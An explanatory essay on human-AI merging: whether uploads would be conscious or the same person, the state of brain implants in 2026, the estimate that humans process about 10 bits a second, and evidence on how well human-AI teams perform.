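Now that he is calmer, he notices that he and his mother have the same conversation every night. He feels guilty when he cuts it short, even though she forgets the call within minutes. The guilt does her no good, so he turns it down, and soon he is phoning only on Sundays. He still feels a slight urge to call each evening at the old time. He sees no purpose in it, so he removes it. Then he has a program call her in his voice. She sounds happy, and he stops listening to the recordings. When her care home writes to say she has died, he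 finishes what he is doing before he reads the letter.

At fifty, Henrik would have been appalled by the man he became. Before every edit, he honestly checked that it fit his values, and it did, but each edit changed the values he used to judge the next one.

Henrik could prevent this by judging every edit by his original values. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a design by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for a system that accepts a change to itself only if it predicts that the change will serve its original goal better. Goertzel argues that the system would either keep its goal or stop acting. Henrik has no such precise statement of his goals, but he could store an unedited copy of himself and wake it to ask its permission. He would need to give someone else control of this arrangement before the first edit, since the later Henrik might not see the point.

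The copy would also preserve Henrik's mistakes. If he was a snob at fifty, the copy might veto an edit that made him less of one. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that earlier generations often had different values from later ones, and they don't assume that present values are ideal. So it might be better to let the later Henrik argue with the copy than to give the copy an automatic veto. Someone could perhaps have talked Henrik out of his snobbery at fifty, but it is hard to think of an argument that would have persuaded him not to care whether his mother was alive.

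## The case that the person would not survive the merger

Henrik seemed to survive the whole process and become a man who would have appalled his younger self. But according to some philosophers, he may have died on the day of his upload, and a new person, or an unconscious program, made the edits.

### Schneider's imaginary shop

The philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a shop in 2040 that sells brain enhancements, and asks what people should buy. She told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that one product would give customers the mathematical ability of a savant, and another the meditative states of a Zen master. The most ambitious product, Merge, would gradually enhance all of a customer's mental functions and transfer them to the cloud over five years.

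Schneider considers herself a transhumanist, and she assumes that the products are medically safe. But she worries that microchips may not be able to support consciousness. If they can't, replacing parts of the brain would diminish the customer's experience, and by the end of the five years there would be nobody left to experience anything. Consciousness would also limit how far people could enhance themselves, while AI systems without it could go further.

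Even if chips can support consciousness, Merge might end the life of the person who bought it. If people need their brains in order to exist, then replacing too much of the brain would kill them, which Schneider calls "brain drain". If people are instead their memories and character, then changing these too much could also end their lives. Schneider warns that people might end their lives by enhancing themselves without knowing it, in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*.

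Present implants are far from Merge. The implant in the speech study records brain activity without replacing any of the brain. Some people with implants have described effects on their sense of self, but none has had a large part of their brain replaced with chips.

### Whether chips could support consciousness

Nobody knows why brain activity comes with experience, such as the taste of coffee. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Biological theorists think it depends on something more specific to brains. Chalmers favours functionalism, partly because he finds it no easier to see how neurons could produce experience than how silicon could.

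Chalmers's main argument starts with gradual replacement, during which the patient would behave as usual and, if asked, say that nothing had changed. He considers three things that might happen to her conscious experience.

The patient's conscious experience might vanish all at once when the surgeons replace one particular component. But they could replace that component in ten smaller steps, then divide those steps again. Eventually they would find either that her experience faded gradually or that replacing one tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, ended it entirely. Chalmers considers the second outcome extremely unlikely.

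Her experience might instead fade. Halfway through, she might see a tomato in black and white while sincerely describing how red it was. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, even though she could still think as well as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes she would probably stay fully conscious to the end. By the same reasoning, a complete upload with the same organisation would be conscious.

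People can be wrong about their own experience. Some who go blind through brain damage insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture, so other people can tell that something is wrong. Chalmers's patient, however, would make no noticeable mistakes.

Agar (2011) makes a closer comparison in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* by imagining a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant reminds her of names. If the assistant were inside her head without her knowing, her mind could shrink while she performed as well as before. This example makes it easier to imagine experience fading during gradual replacement than Chalmers suggests, though it doesn't show that experience would fade.

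Chalmers also assumes that exact substitutes for neurons are possible. A comment on Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* suggests that the substitutes need not be exact, because brains are noisy and differ a lot. Small errors might be harmless as long as they did not build up.

The blogger Disagreeable Me (2013) reports in *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* that the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci often compares consciousness to photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every chemical reaction in a leaf, but the simulation produces no sugar. Pigliucci thinks a simulated brain might similarly fail to produce experience.

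Chalmers replies that a simulation has some properties of the thing it simulates and lacks others. A simulated computer really does compute, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet. He thinks consciousness is more like computing, because the neuron-replacement argument persuades him that it stays the same as long as the organisation does. The comparison with photosynthesis is a good reason not to assume that a simulation has every property of the thing it simulates. But it counts against uploading only if consciousness is like sugar, which simulated photosynthesis does not produce, and the two philosophers disagree about whether it is.

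Pigliucci's better argument, in his chapter of Blackford and Broderick's *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), is that neurons grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, and most materials can do none of this. Nobody knows whether silicon neurons could work as well as living ones, which is a question for experiment. John Danaher, who reviewed the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds this persuasive. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they can observe from outside everything a heart has to do. They cannot observe experience from outside, so they do not know which features of a neuron to copy, and copying all of them would just produce another biological brain.

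Pigliucci denies that a digital computer could be conscious merely by processing information in the right way. As Blackford explains in his introduction to the collection, Pigliucci does not claim that only living things can be conscious. He might accept an artificial neuron that shared enough of a real neuron's physical powers, but not software that modelled one. A sceptic of his kind could therefore accept some versions of gradual replacement and still reject moving the mind to a data centre, which is what Merge would do.

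In the recent paper *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang argues that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in one particular physical system, so nobody can extract its structure and continue it elsewhere. If Wang is right, a conscious upload would have its own consciousness and not the original person's.

Agar suggests that a mind running a million times faster than ours might have no thoughts that lasted long enough to be conscious, because the brain's fastest work, such as judging where a tennis ball will land, is unconscious. That would be a problem for people who want to upload to keep up with AI. But this work is fast relative to the brain's other processes, and if an upload sped up all of them equally, its conscious thoughts would still be slow compared with its reflexes.

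### What makes someone the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. That depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers have several accounts of this.

On the psychological continuity account, a person lasts as long as her memories, intentions and character continue, with each stage growing out of the one before. Many transhumanists accept a version of this account called patternism. Patternists think of the mind as something like a program that the brain runs, so a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues. Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water is always changing, but the shape can last for years.

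Other philosophers think that a person is a living brain or body and lasts only as long as it does. Derek Parfit argued that people should care about whether someone in the future will be psychologically connected to them in the right way, rather than whether that someone will be them, and that more than one future person could have this connection.

The accounts have these consequences for someone who merges, assuming that the resulting mind is conscious:

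| Account | Implant | Gradual replacement | Scan-and-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | She survives unless it drastically changes her memories or character | She survives if the new parts carry on her mental life | She may survive, if a scan is the right kind of link |
| Patternism | She survives while her pattern lasts | She survives | She survives, perhaps several times over |
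| Brain or body | She survives | She dies once too little of her brain is left | She dies when the scan destroys her brain |
| Parfit's view | What matters continues unless her mind changes drastically | What matters continues | What matters continues, even if the copy is not her |

Patternism seems the most favorable of these to merging, but it fits copying better than enhancement. An upload that thinks just as Kurzweil does has his pattern, while an implant that makes his memory a thousand times larger changes it. If the pattern had to stay exactly the same, a person could not survive learning Portuguese. Patternists therefore have to let the pattern change over time and explain how much it can change before the person no longer exists.

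Schneider also mentions the view that there is no self, and that "I" is just a grammatical convenience. Someone who believed this would have no survival to worry about, though she might still want to merge because she thought more intelligence would make the universe better.

Taveira's thesis *From Carbon to Silicon* (2025), which argues that a person can survive uploading, describes a patient dying after a car crash. She can have her mind uploaded to a supercomputer that will control a new body, or have a dangerous operation to transplant her brain into a new body. If she is her brain, only the transplant could save her, but if she is her memories and character, the upload may be safer.

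Philosophers tend to favour the psychological account but doubt that people would survive uploading. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. About 44 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, compared with 19 percent for a biological view. But among the roughly 1,000 who gave an opinion on replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 54 percent considered it death and 27 percent survival.

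Doubts about whether computers can be conscious probably explain some of this. Respondents also considered a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds a new biological one from different matter. Opinion was much closer in that case, with 40 percent choosing death and 35 percent survival.

### Two people with one past

Schneider argues against patternism with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he is still in his old body and still has the tumour. The scan has worked, but only the android will benefit from it. Under the contract, the android gets Jake's possessions and the man who was scanned retires to a colony on the Moon.

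Both of them remember signing the contract and have Jake's character and plans. If having Jake's pattern were enough to make someone Jake, both would be Jake, and so they would be the same person as each other. But they are two different people, since one is dying on the Moon while the other is healthy on Earth. Schneider concludes that having the pattern is not enough.

Schneider suggests adding a requirement that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the scanner meets this requirement, unlike the android, so he is Jake. Schneider thinks it would rule out every kind of uploading. That seems right for scan-and-copy, but in gradual replacement the artificial neurons could replace the original ones one by one in the same skull. The path would break only if the processing then moved somewhere else.

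The story also casts doubt on scans that destroy the brain. If the scan had killed Jake, the android would still have the same body and memories as it does in the novel. If the android is not Jake while the original lives, it is hard to see why the original's death would make it Jake. Pigliucci thinks this argument is decisive and that anyone who uploads destructively commits suicide. Danaher points out that Chalmers had already set out the same argument, along with several replies.

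One reply is that a person survives as whoever most closely continues them. If the scan had killed Jake, the android would have been his closest continuer. It did not, so his closest continuer is the man on the Moon. This gives a definite answer, but it makes the android's identity depend on whether somebody else is still alive.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like one printed copy of it. The same person could then exist in many copies, and someone who had been copied would have no reason to mind dying as long as another copy survived. Most people in that position would not feel this way.

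Chalmers thinks the best reply for an optimist about uploading comes from Parfit, who discussed a case in which surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into separate bodies and both halves keep working. Neither of the resulting people would be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. But the original would be connected to each of them in the way that Parfit thinks matters in survival. Jake would likewise have two futures, a short one on the Moon and a long one on Earth.

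The man on the Moon might reply that he will never experience any of the android's long life. Parfit would answer that no deeper fact makes one of them the real Jake, so he has lost less than he thinks. That may be true, but people who upload to escape death usually want more than a successor who remembers them.

### Chalmers's case for gradual replacement

Chalmers is more optimistic about gradual replacement. He imagines a man named Dave and supposes that surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain each month with circuits that work just as the tissue did. After one month, the patient is surely still Dave. If each later month also leaves him the same person, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of the original brain is left.

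Anyone who denies that Dave survives the gradual replacement of his neurons seems to have to say that he dies in a particular month. Since the surgeons could work in smaller steps, perhaps there must even be a single neuron whose replacement kills him. Neurons die in healthy people too, so by that standard people might be dying in the course of ordinary life without noticing.

Critics can answer that Dave disappears gradually. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* describes a picture of a man that somebody overlays, line by line, with a picture of his identical evil twin. Nobody can say when the change happens, but the picture ends up showing the twin, so a series of changes too small to notice can replace one thing with another. However, the picture could come to show the twin because he already existed. Dave has no second person to turn into unless the artificial brain is already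 somebody else's, and critics need to prove that it is.

Chalmers strengthens his case by supposing that Dave stays awake throughout. No single replacement is large enough to interrupt Dave's experience, so one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to believe that the same person remains at the end.

But survival probably does not require an unbroken stream of consciousness. *Killed by bad philosophy* describes an operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain until patterned activity between the neurons stops, sometimes for up to an hour. Hardly anyone thinks that the patient who wakes up is a different person. This is mildly encouraging for people whose brain activity would have to stop during an upload, although the surgical patient, unlike an uploaded person, wakes with the same brain.

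Chalmers's argument may also imply that people would survive scan-and-copy. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds should be different. If the time keeps shrinking, the surgeons end up replacing everything at once, which is very close to scan-and-copy. But Jake's story suggests that people would not survive scan-and-copy, so at least one of the arguments must be wrong. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual replacement preserves the person and much less sure about instant replacement.

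In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends this combination of views against Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who think that either both methods preserve the person or neither does. By their estimate, replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. If replacement at that speed is safe but instant replacement is fatal, then either the procedure starts to kill at some particular speed, which seems arbitrary, or people partly survive at a range of speeds, which seems just as strange.

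Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary things too. A tree can replace its parts over many years and remain the same tree, but instantly destroying and replacing all its cells would produce a new tree. He thinks this is because a lasting thing causes its own later states. A red ball, for example, is red this afternoon because it was red this morning. With gradual replacement, the brain at each moment still largely causes its own next state, whereas with sudden replacement it does so little or not at all. This explains why speed would matter without requiring a sharp limit. There might be speeds at which nobody could say whether the patient had survived, but that is also true of the tree.

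These arguments all assume that the new parts do exactly what the old ones did, but customers would buy Merge because its parts did more. Chalmers thinks a person could probably survive even a complete redesign of her mind if it happened one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last. Henrik's edits would probably meet that condition.

### Agar's wager

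Agar argues that people need not settle these questions before deciding whether to upload. He compares the choice to betting on either Kurzweil, who thinks that computers can be conscious, or the philosopher John Searle, who thinks that no computer can be conscious just by running a program. Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following an English rule book. His answers might be perfect, but he would not understand a word of them, and he thought that computers also follow rules without understanding.

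Someone who uploads gets a much longer life and a far more powerful mind if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, she dies and a machine takes her place. If she refuses, she lives whichever of them is right, and she can still have any enhancements that leave her brain intact. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 percent sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse, because a 20 percent chance of death is too high.

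The risk of death alone does not show that a person should refuse to upload. Let *p* be the chance that uploading kills her, *U* the value of her life if it succeeds, and *S* the value of her life if she refuses. If death counts as zero, uploading has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*U* is greater than *S*. If *p* is 20 percent, life after a successful upload only has to be more than 1.25 times as good as staying biological, and Kurzweil expects it to be far better than that.

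So Agar also has to argue that *U* is not much greater than *S*. He expects medicine to extend biological lives greatly before uploading becomes possible, so people would have a lot to lose. He also thinks that modest enhancements would give people most of what they want. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they care about.

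Radical enhancement might even be worse than the modest kind. Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would stop caring about their children as that they would be unable to protect them. This is his most persuasive reason to fear radical enhancement, because a mind a million times more powerful is worth little to a mother if it no longer loves her daughter. But she could upload without enhancing herself much, so it isn't a reason to fear uploading itself.

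The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that nobody can live by a rule against doing anything that might cause death, because too many actions would break it. According to IEET, Levy takes no position on whether uploading would be rational. His objection works against Agar's claim that any uncertainty makes uploading irrational, since people reasonably accept a small risk of death when they drive to the cinema. The objection is weaker if the risk is 20 percent, which few people would accept for anything short of an emergency.

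The size of the risk is still a matter of opinion. Agar suspected that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to Searle's argument. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from the same 2020 survey, show that 67 percent of the philosophers who gave an opinion, most of them not specialists in the mind, thought that the room does not understand Chinese. Yet 39 percent accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27 percent rejected this. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat such figures as a guide to the truth, but the figures make it hard to dismiss either side.

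Agar's figure of 20 percent covers only the risk that the upload is not conscious. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that her upload would be conscious and 60 percent sure that a conscious upload would be her. Her chance of surviving is then 48 percent, so a successful upload would have to be more than twice as good as staying as she is to justify the risk. Replacing her brain gradually might improve those odds.

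Earlier customers could not tell a prospective customer much about the risk. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. Agar replies that uploads would insist they were conscious even if Searle were right. Chalmers is probably correct about what people would come to believe, but the belief would spread just as easily if it were false.

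Someone who is about to die has much less to lose. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a terminally ill person. Schneider is convinced that an upload would only be a double, but she says that if she had a brain tumour and a month to live, she might try some brain chips and hope that brain drain did not set in.

### Aims that outlive the person

Suppose Leila, a botanist, has spent thirty years trying to save a rare orchid. A scan destroys her brain, and her upload carries on the work. It wants everything she wanted and treats her students as kindly as she did. After ten years, the orchid is growing wild again.

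Leila's aims and her regard for other people have survived. But if people are their brains, she died ten years ago, and the upload, if it is conscious, is a different person who enjoys the orchids. If the upload is not conscious, nobody enjoys them, and a world containing only such uploads would be the society without conscious beings that Bostrom fears.

Leila might not mind very much about the orchid, because she wanted it to recover whether or not she was there to see it, just as people leave money in their wills to causes that will outlast them. A copy can take over that aim completely. But she also wanted to watch her son grow up, and a copy cannot take over an aim that includes her. The upload would describe its own wish in the same words, but if it is not Leila, it wants to watch him itself, and her wish can never come true.

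A person could survive gradual replacement. If surgeons uploaded Henrik one neuron at a time and Chalmers is right, then Henrik survived the upload and every edit that followed, and he was still conscious when the letter about his mother arrived.

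## What a human brain can add to a machine it is joined to

A person who survives merging with her aims intact may still have little to contribute to the merged mind. Her contribution depends on how much information can pass between her brain and the machine, and on whether a person can improve the work of a machine that already outperforms her. Researchers have measured something close to both.

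### Implants in late 2026

Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that more than 30 people had received a Neuralink implant by late November 2026. That month US regulators let the company begin a pivotal trial of the device, which is still experimental. Regulators use such trials to decide whether a device can go on sale. Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the disease of the man in the speech study.

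Several other groups have put electrodes in or near people's brains:

| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex, on flexible threads | 1,024 |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex, on fine wires | 421 |
| Precision Layer 7 | On the surface of the brain | 1,024 |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 16 |
| NEO (Tsinghua University and Neuracle) | On the membrane around the brain | 8 |

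Devices that need less invasive surgery usually give a blurrier signal. Synchron's doctors reach the brain through a vein in the neck instead of opening the skull, but electrodes inside a vein pick up only the combined activity of many neurons. The ten people in the company's first two trials used the device mainly to select and click. Precision lays a thin film on the brain, and US regulators cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days' use. In China, paralysed people have used NEO to close a powered glove around objects. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences went deeper in 2025, placing flexible electrodes in the cortex of a man who had lost all four limbs. He used them to play chess and racing games.

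A high electrode count does not guarantee a fast link. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation, most of his Neuralink threads slipped out of place, and only about 15 percent of them still worked. Engineers rewrote the software that interpreted the remaining signals, and he was soon faster than before the threads moved. By May 2024 he had reached 8 bits a second in a game of clicking squares on a grid. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

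*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits a second for an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit for Brainfingers, which people wear on the forehead. Arbaugh scored his 8 bits in a game that was a different test, so his score doesn't prove that he would beat a mouse. But it suggests that an implant can come close to one, which is a great improvement on the mouth-held stick he used before.

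### Speaking through an implant

Neuralink is also testing its implant for speech, in a trial called VOICE. In October 2026 it announced that one participant with ALS had produced 75 words a minute in the first week, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with a word error rate of 5.8 percent. If the errors fell at random, about 55 percent of ten-word sentences would be entirely correct.

The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) points out that the company did not say what kind of test this was or how stable the results were. The plan for VOICE is to recruit about six people, mainly to find out whether the device or the surgery harms them within a year.

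The man in the speech study is slower, at 56 words a minute, but there is far more evidence about him. Huxiu (2026), another Chinese site, reports more than 3,800 hours of home use and over 180,000 sentences. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes him working full time without researchers present. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren in a phone call.

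One of Neuralink's demonstrations that autumn looked more like merging, but the implant still did the job of a keyboard. A VOICE participant who could no longer speak called up Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI, and gave it a task by imagining the words. Anyone else could have typed the same instruction. Gubailovsky, writing for the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that the participant also phoned his wife in a synthesised voice and entered text in apps without a keyboard.

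Another demonstration suggests why such a link might stay fairly slow. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) describes how a participant named Kenneth Shock started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. Confirming takes time, but without it the device might say aloud something he had only considered saying.

### The estimate of 10 bits a second

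The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think the brain would limit the speed of even a perfect implant. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that people think, perceive and act at about 10 bits a second.

Their simplest example is the game of Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰). If the guesser usually wins, the other player chose from about a million possibilities in the few seconds she had to think. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, or less than 10 bits a second.

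For typing, they start with an expert who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. A keyboard with 32 keys could carry 5 bits per character if every key were equally likely, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. The typist therefore works at 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That number is close to 2¹⁰, which corresponds to 10 bits.

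The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing.

People are about as slow when they only have to look, so slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One competitor, Tommy Cherry, studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits a second. Another memorised 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

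The same method gives a rough comparison between implants and ordinary ways of producing words, ignoring errors:

| Way of producing words | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that reads imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Man in the speech study | 56 | 4.7 |
| VOICE participant, first week | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

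The figure for the average typist comes from a study of 168,000 volunteers that The New York Times (2024) describes. The best speech implants are now faster than ordinary typing but still about half as fast as talking, so a healthy person would instruct an AI more slowly with an implant than by speaking.

Implants will probably get faster, but if Zheng and Meister are right, their speed will level off at around that of conversation, because people can't decide what to say any faster. Meister said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that Musk could communicate with a computer as quickly by telephone as through an implant. He and Zheng use "the Musk illusion" to mean the feeling of having far more to say than speech can convey. They think people feel this way because they could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and so feel as if they were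 having them all at once.

A faster connection between a brain and a machine speeds up only the communication part of a task. Suppose Yusuf plans bus timetables with an AI and must tell it whether a village can lose its evening service. He thinks for 30 seconds about the nurses who come home on the last bus, then takes one second to say "no". A perfect implant would cut only one second from the 31 he needs to respond.

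### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is a round number, and their own measurements run from about 5 to 50. Reading is 28 to 45, and recognising objects is 30 to 50. Speech has two values, 13 for English and 39 for an average of 17 languages, mainly because the lower figure takes more account of how well listeners can predict what comes next. The estimate is therefore quite loose, but this does little to help Musk's proposal, because he hopes for a gain of several orders of magnitude and the disagreement is about a factor of four or five.

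The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters a great deal for building a robotic leg but less here, because a superintelligence would have little need for a person's help with balance.

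In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle makes the good point that a slow message can still need a detailed recording. He has an obvious interest in the subject, since he runs the brain-implant company Paradromics. But a speed camera also needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the plate has only a few characters. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to work out reliably which word a person means.

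He also argues that people want more from their senses than the information they act on. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could send that bit to a robot that throws the ball for him, but he would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but it does not show that an implant would make anyone more useful to a machine.

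A harder objection is that all these measurements come from behaviour, so they could miss a faster stream of thoughts that people have never been able to express. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open empirical question, and present implants can't settle it because they are slower than speech. If someone with a good implant learned to compose and approve new text several times faster than anyone can talk, that would be strong evidence for a hidden stream.

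Jiang doubts that the stream would be thousands of times faster. Mammals' brains differ in size by a factor of several thousand, but their electrical rhythms have much the same timing, perhaps because every brain has to control muscles that contract at similar speeds. That argument is speculative. A more practical reason for doubt is that a person usually has several words half prepared before she picks one. An implant with more electrodes could detect more of these words, but none of them would be what she meant to say until she chose it.

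An implant might still pass on a lot of information about its user. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, emotion and the brain's error signals among the things a better device could read. If Yusuf felt uneasy about a timetable before he knew why, the AI could detect this and ask him about it. The signal might carry far more than 10 bits a second and be valuable to a machine designed to serve him. But he would not think any faster, and somebody would still have to decide what his unease meant.

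### Sending information in

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a similar case about sending data into the brain. He wrote that the eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. People are limited, he argued, by how quickly they can extract meaning from the data. An implant would deliver more data without increasing their capacity to understand it, and a healthy person could get most of the same benefits from a screen without risking infection or bleeding in the brain.

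Zheng and Meister give an even higher estimate. They calculate that each of the eye's 6 million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. The retina compresses this to 100 million or less before it enters the optic nerve. By either estimate, people receive at least hundreds of thousands of times more information than they use.

Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. The pattern of activity that means "harbour" in one brain might mean nothing in another. People can still share ideas by talking, because each listener translates the words into her own brain's terms. Sotala and Valpola reply that a brain and an exocortex could learn each other's signals over months or years. That may be possible, but it would be much slower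 than a download.

Jiang thinks physical skills would be even harder to install. A pianist's ability depends on the length and strength of her fingers, how the keys feel to her, and years of hearing and correcting wrong notes. If surgeons could copy her brain activity into someone with smaller hands, his fingers would miss the keys. Brain stimulation might help him learn faster, but he would still have to practise.

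At present, implants can write mostly artificial touches and spots of light into the brain. The nearest thing to writing a memory is reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recorded from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in people who already had electrodes there because of epilepsy. While the patients memorised pictures, the researchers stimulated the region with patterns modelled on each patient's own brain activity during successful attempts. Memory improved by more than a third. But the patients still had to see the pictures in the usual way, and the device only helped them remember what they had seen.

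Zheng and Meister were too pessimistic about artificial sight. They wrote that retinal implants had been "altogether unsuccessful" and proposed having a computer describe the scene aloud instead. A year later, Holz and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* that 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with a new implant could see meaningfully better. Many could read again. The chip sits under a damaged part of the retina and stimulates the surviving cells, so the patients' own visual systems still interpret the signals. The implant restores visual input that most people already have, and it gives no sign that people would benefit from more input than healthy eyes provide.

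People limited to 10 bits a second would be poor at supervising details, but they could still set a direction. Over a 16-hour day, that rate comes to 576,000 bits, which at 1 bit per character is about 115,000 words, the length of a long novel. That is too little to approve every decision of a superintelligence, but enough to tell it a good deal about what a person wants.

### Chess players and their computers

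The amount of information a person can send to a machine matters only if some of it is useful. Chess provides the longest record of people trying to improve on machines that outplay them.

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines had removed most of his advantage. He was better than Topalov at calculating tactics, but the computers now did that for both players.

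In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament in which people could use any computers to help them play. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won. They ran three computers at once and were skilled at getting them to examine positions deeply. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better method.

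This is the most encouraging result on record for people who hope to merge with machines, because it means a person can help a machine without being better than it at the task. Cramton and Stephen could not calculate better than their computers, but they knew which positions to investigate and what to do when the programs disagreed.

The advantage did not last, because as engines improved, a player who overruled one became more likely to be making a mistake. Correspondence players are still allowed to consult engines and take days over a move, but most games in their top events are now draws, which leaves a clever human very little to add.

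A human partner can be less accurate than the machine overall and still improve the team's accuracy, provided she is more accurate in the cases where she overrules it. If she overrules it in a fraction *d* of cases, and in those cases she is right with probability *h* and the machine would have been right with probability *m*, the team's accuracy is the machine's plus *d*(*h* − *m*). She therefore has to know when to step in, which gets harder as the machine's mistakes become rarer and more difficult to recognise.

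### Experiments with human-AI teams

Many experiments have tested such teams on other work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together, which gave 370 comparisons.

Hedges' *g* divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. On average, somebody who had both a person and an AI available would have got better results by using only the stronger one.

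The average combines gains and losses. Working together improved on the people's results when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the AI's results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone, the AI scored 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone, the AI scored 73 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. The people who knew birds could tell when to trust the AI, while those judging the reviews often overruled it when it was right.

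The hotel reviews are the more worrying case for a merged mind, because a superintelligence would be the stronger partner at almost everything. The type of work also mattered. Teaming up reduced performance on decisions, where people had to choose among set answers, and worked better for creating things such as text or images. However, only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work, and the gain there was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

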